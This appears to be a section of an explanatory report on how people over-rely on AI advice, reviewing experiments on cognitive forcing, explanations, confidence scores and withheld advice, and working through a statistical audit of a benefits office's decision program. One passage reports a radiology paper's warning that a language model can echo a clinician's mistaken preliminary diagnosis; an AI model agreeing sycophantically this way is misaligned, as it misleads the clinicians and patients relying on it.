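Cognitive forcing means arranging a task so that a person has to think before she can accept an answer. Doctors use checklists and diagnostic time-outs for this purpose. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried three versions with AI advice. Some people gave their own answer before they saw the AI's suggestion and could then change it. Others waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and still others saw it only if they clicked a button.

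The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in three meals out of four. The table compares cognitive forcing with showing the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately.

| Share of answers with the right ingredient | No AI | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
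|---|---|---|---|
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing reduced the share of answers that followed its advice from 64% to 48%. But people who had the AI still did much worse on those meals than people without it.

Forcing made almost no difference to accuracy across all the meals, so it must have led people to give some wrong answers when the AI was right. Their accuracy on those meals fell from about 72% to 67%, by a rough calculation from these averages. Chance could explain a drop of that size. If the drop is real, forcing would have lowered overall accuracy from about 69% to 65% had the AI been right 95% of the time. An office might still accept that loss if the errors that forcing prevents are the most harmful ones.

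The experiment found no clear difference between the three versions in their effects, but a 30-second wait on each of 200 cases takes 100 minutes of an officer's day, while a button to request the advice takes almost no time. However, people already have to ask a chatbot for advice, and in the experiments with trick puzzles they followed most of the wrong answers they asked for.

Buçinca and colleagues also compared people by their "need for cognition", or how much they enjoy demanding thought. Among people high in it, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers on the meals the AI got wrong from 2% to 11%. Among the others, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. But both groups got much better at picking the right ingredient (from 8% to 29% in the first group and from 9% to 26% in the second), so people who enjoy hard thinking less also benefited.

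The paper reports that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that protected them best, though the differences were small. On five-point scales, people rated their trust in the AI at 3.72 with forcing and 3.91 without it, and their wish to use the system often at 3.62 with forcing and 3.78 without it. Both differences could be due to chance, but people did rate the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64).

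Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three kinds of forcing did not reduce the AI's influence. *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles people give to language models, cites work suggesting that forcing can worsen automation bias.

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested cognitive forcing on longer AI output. They had 214 people review plans and drafts that GPT-4o had written for five tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Before judging the draft, one group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to consider what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

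According to the abstract, the assumptions exercise reduced overreliance most effectively. People who did it accepted fewer faulty drafts than those who did the what-if exercise, but no exercise differed detectably from having none. In the paper's adjusted model, the assumptions exercise is associated with less accurate feedback, while the raw averages show more accurate feedback. The model also reverses which tasks were hard, so the researchers may have coded the outcome backwards. Until this is resolved, the experiment is weak evidence either way.

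A milder remedy is to have the officer read the file before she sees the recommendation. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people Amazon product reviews and an AI summary that was randomly chosen to be favourable or unfavourable. The summary shifted opinions in its direction by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when people read it before the reviews, and by about 0.4 when they read it afterwards. The reviews had much the same influence whether people read them first or second. The experiment measured opinions, so it can't show which order produced better judgments.

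The officer should also avoid telling a chatbot her first judgment. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* warns that a clinician's mistaken preliminary diagnosis can lead a model to make the same mistake, and the model's confident reply then seems to confirm it. The paper suggests that clinicians record their own view and the model's separately before sharing either, but it doesn't test this.

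It may also help to ask people why they changed their minds. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists rated mammograms, reassessed them with an AI's output and gave reasons for any change. They said either that the AI had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked or that they simply trusted it more than themselves. Trust was the main reason when their confidence changed but their rating did not. An office that collected such reasons could see how often its officers had gone back to the evidence, as far as people can report this accurately.

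### Explanations and stated uncertainty

An explanation should let a person see when the AI's reasoning is bad. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* on three datasets, using an AI about as accurate as the participants. People working with the AI did better than either did alone, but explanations didn't increase the gain. They made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent, without examining its content.

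*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) argues that people weigh the effort of checking advice against the benefit. On harder tasks, where an explanation saved more work, people relied less on wrong advice when it came with an explanation than when they saw only a prediction. They relied on wrong advice more when the explanation was difficult to understand, and less when they could earn a bonus for doing the task properly. According to *AI Watchdog*, the evidence comes from five studies with 731 people.

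A useful explanation for the benefits officer might be "undeclared second job, payslip on page 14". She can check that in a minute, while reading the file takes ten. At that rate, she could check 200 such explanations in under half of her seven-hour day. A chart of how much weight the program gave to 30 factors would save her no time, because she would still have to read the file to see whether the program was right.

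Even a good explanation can mislead. If the officer looks only at page 14, she may miss a letter on page 20 that explains the payslip. An AI can also give a fluent explanation for a wrong answer. *Who Does What?* cites research by Steyvers and colleagues in which explanations led people to overestimate how accurate a language model's answers were. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review of AI in sepsis care, describes a randomised study in which a biased model made clinicians less accurate, and explanations didn't fully undo the harm.

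Showing how confident the program is in each recommendation could help people decide which ones to check closely. Suppose 10 of the day's 200 recommendations are wrong, and the program marks 20 as uncertain, including five of the wrong ones. The officer can read those 20 files in 200 minutes and perhaps catch all five errors. The other five are among the 180 recommendations that now look safer, so she may be less likely to catch them.

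The experimental evidence for showing people the AI's confidence is also mixed. In the meal experiment, some people saw the AI's confidence whenever it was low, and they did no better than people who saw only the explanation. Wang and colleagues cite a study of housing estimates in which confidence scores helped people adjust their trust. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) cites another study, in which a chatbot's first-person expressions of uncertainty reduced overreliance when people were looking up information. Confidence scores also can't reveal mistakes the program makes with high confidence.

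### Advice only where it helps

If people misuse uncertain advice, as the radiologists in the X-ray study did, a designer could have the program withhold it. The designer could also aim the advice at cases that people find difficult.

*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) compared these approaches in a hiring game with 1,083 people. Players decided whether to hire each of 25 invented applicants. They could see which job an applicant wanted, while the algorithm could see only a personality type from A to E. All the engineering applicants were good, compared with 60% of those for sales and 40% of those for communications. An algorithm working alone could get at most 76% of decisions right.

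| Advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 69.5% |
| Best prediction for all applicants | 76.2% |
| Best prediction for sales and communications applicants only | 81.6% |
| Best prediction for all applicants, withheld for types B and C | 78.8% |
| Best prediction for sales and communications applicants only, withheld for types B and C | 80.1% |

The most successful algorithm always gave a recommendation, and differed from the ordinary one only in recommending against type E. Anyone who followed it blindly would have done no better than with the ordinary algorithm, which already made the best possible predictions from personality type. But people mostly knew to ignore its advice about engineers, and its advice about everyone else was better. They departed from its recommendations 25.6% of the time, compared with 19.7% for the ordinary algorithm, so a manager who chose the algorithm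 with fewer overrides would have picked the less successful one.

The lead over the better of the two withholding designs could be due to chance (81.6% against 80.1%). In theory that withholding design was the best, because a perfectly rational player would have made only one mistake with it, but real players made about five. The design may have been too complicated, since 376 of the 961 people who received advice got a question about how their algorithm worked wrong.

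To copy this approach, a designer has to know where people already judge well. Few offices have a group as clear-cut as the engineers. McLaughlin and Spiess propose training the algorithm on people's past mistakes as well as on outcomes. This requires records of decisions people made without advice and a way to tell which were wrong.

Withholding advice can also change how people treat the advice that remains. Wolczynski and colleagues had 455 people make eight personal finance decisions with an AI's help. For some participants, the AI gave no advice on two of the middle four decisions. Everyone got advice on the last two. On those, the roughly 30% of participants who considered themselves most expert accepted the advice 53.3% of the time if the AI had withheld advice earlier and 38.2% if it had always given it. Everyone else accepted advice slightly less often if the AI had withheld some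 earlier (68.1% against 73.4%), but that difference could be due to chance.

The self-rated experts also found the task less tiring when the AI was sometimes silent. But the advice was always sound, so the experiment can't show whether they would also have accepted more bad advice. The researchers had told people that the AI would give advice when it was likely to help, but its silences were random. In an office, an officer who believes such a statement may take silence to mean that a file is fine. That would be an error of omission if the program was silent because it couldn't assess the file.

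### Workload, training and unopened files

The officer who spent 80 minutes a day explaining 20 rejections didn't have to explain her acceptances. In the same time, she could explain 20 decisions that the office picked at random, whether she accepted or rejected the advice. Rejecting would then take no more work than accepting. Managers would see fewer explanations of rejections, but would see some of the reasoning behind acceptances. The office should also expect more needless rejections, as happened in the emissions experiment when rejecting took no extra typing.

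She would need 2,000 minutes to read all 200 files, so the work would take nearly five officers. Protecting time for only some of the files would require fewer officers. If she spends 200 minutes reading the 20 files that the program marked as uncertain, she has 73 seconds for each of the others. But time alone may not be enough. In the chatbot puzzles and the pathology study, people followed wrong advice about as often without a time limit as with one.

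Training can give people practice at catching errors. The sepsis review recommends simulations with deliberately wrong AI advice but reports no test of them. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* describes a simulation of this kind, in which clinicians reviewed patients in a realistic mock-up. Some of the AI's recommendations were dangerous, such as steeply increasing a drug that raises blood pressure for a patient whose pressure was already high. The researchers recorded whether clinicians rejected these recommendations or asked a senior colleague for help.

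Practice on planted errors might help people judge advice for themselves, but the best evidence for this is indirect. In the chatbot puzzles, feedback and a bonus together roughly doubled the share of wrong answers that people rejected. Trainers have to tell staff how often the real program is wrong, so that the practice doesn't lead them to reject good advice.

None of this helps with files nobody opens. In the earlier example, an official opened the top 100 of 1,000 files, and the other 900 contained 15 problems. If the office draws 60 of those 900 at random and examines them thoroughly, it will find one problem on average. If the tool were worse and the 900 contained 50 problems, the office would find three or four.

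A sample of 60 gives only a rough warning. If 15 of the 900 files had problems, the sample would miss all of them about a third of the time, and finding none would still be consistent with around 40 problem files. Checking 60 files is also a lot of work to find one problem, so a manager who counts only the problems found will be tempted to stop. The sample is still worth having, because the office learns something about the 900 and the program gets records that its own ranking didn't select.

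### A worked audit

An office can test its program and its remedies on its own cases. Suppose the benefits office takes 1,000 files, each needing a decision on whether to reduce a payment. The program makes a recommendation for every file, but the officers see it for only 500, chosen at random. Later, when wage records arrive, reviewers work out the right answer for each file without knowing the recommendation or the officer's decision. At half an hour a file, this takes them 500 hours.

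The program turns out to have been right on 400 files in each group.

| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that match the recommendation | 350 of 500 (70%) | 410 of 500 (82%) |
| Officer right when the program was right | 300 of 400 (75%) | 340 of 400 (85%) |
| Officer right when the program was wrong | 50 of 100 (50%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |
| Officer right overall | 350 of 500 (70%) | 370 of 500 (74%) |

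The program clearly influences the officers. Agreement rose by 12 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 5 points. On files where the program was wrong, the officers' accuracy fell by 20 points, and the true fall is probably between 7 and 33.

The office still doesn't know whether the program helps. Overall accuracy rose by 4 points, but the margin of error is nearly 6, so the true effect could be anything from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 10. An audit of this size would detect a real gain of 4 points less than a third of the time.

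A standard formula gives the number of files needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a change:

files per group ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the share of decisions that officers get right without the program, and p₂ is the share they get right with it.

| Accuracy without the program | Accuracy with it | Files needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 80% | 290 |
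| 70% | 75% | 1,250 |
| 70% | 74% | 1,970 |
| 70% | 72% | 8,080 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes roughly four times as many files. A small office can therefore tell whether a program greatly improves or damages its decisions, but may never have enough files to detect a change of two points.

These numbers assume that the office randomises files. If it worries that officers will carry over what they learn from the program to files without recommendations, it can hide the recommendations from some officers altogether, but it then needs more cases. One officer's decisions tend to resemble each other, so 50 files from her give less information than one file each from 50 officers. To adjust for this, statisticians divide the number of files by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of files per officer and ρ measures how alike her decisions are. With ten officers in a group, 50 files each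 and a ρ of 0.05, the divisor is 3.45, so the 500 files give about as much information as 145 independent ones.

A more accurate program's errors are harder to study because there are fewer of them. If the program were right 95% of the time, each group of 500 would contain only 25 wrong recommendations. Even if the officers' accuracy on those 25 again fell from 50% to 30%, the margin of error on that 20-point drop would be about 27 points, so the office couldn't rule out that the program had no effect.

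Planted errors can make up for this shortage. The office can take 100 closed files whose right answers it knows, attach wrong recommendations, and mix them into the queue, while making sure that no decision on them affects a real household. If officers follow 60 of the wrong recommendations, the true rate at which they follow such errors is probably between 50% and 70%. If they follow 12 out of 20, the true rate could be from about 40% to 80%. Other officers should judge the same files without the recommendations, for comparison.

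The office might also want to know which officers are careless, but the audit is too small for that. Suppose ten officers get ten planted errors each, and all are equally careful, following half of such errors in the long run. There is still a 43% chance that at least one officer follows eight or more. A manager might then send that officer for retraining when the officer had only been unlucky.
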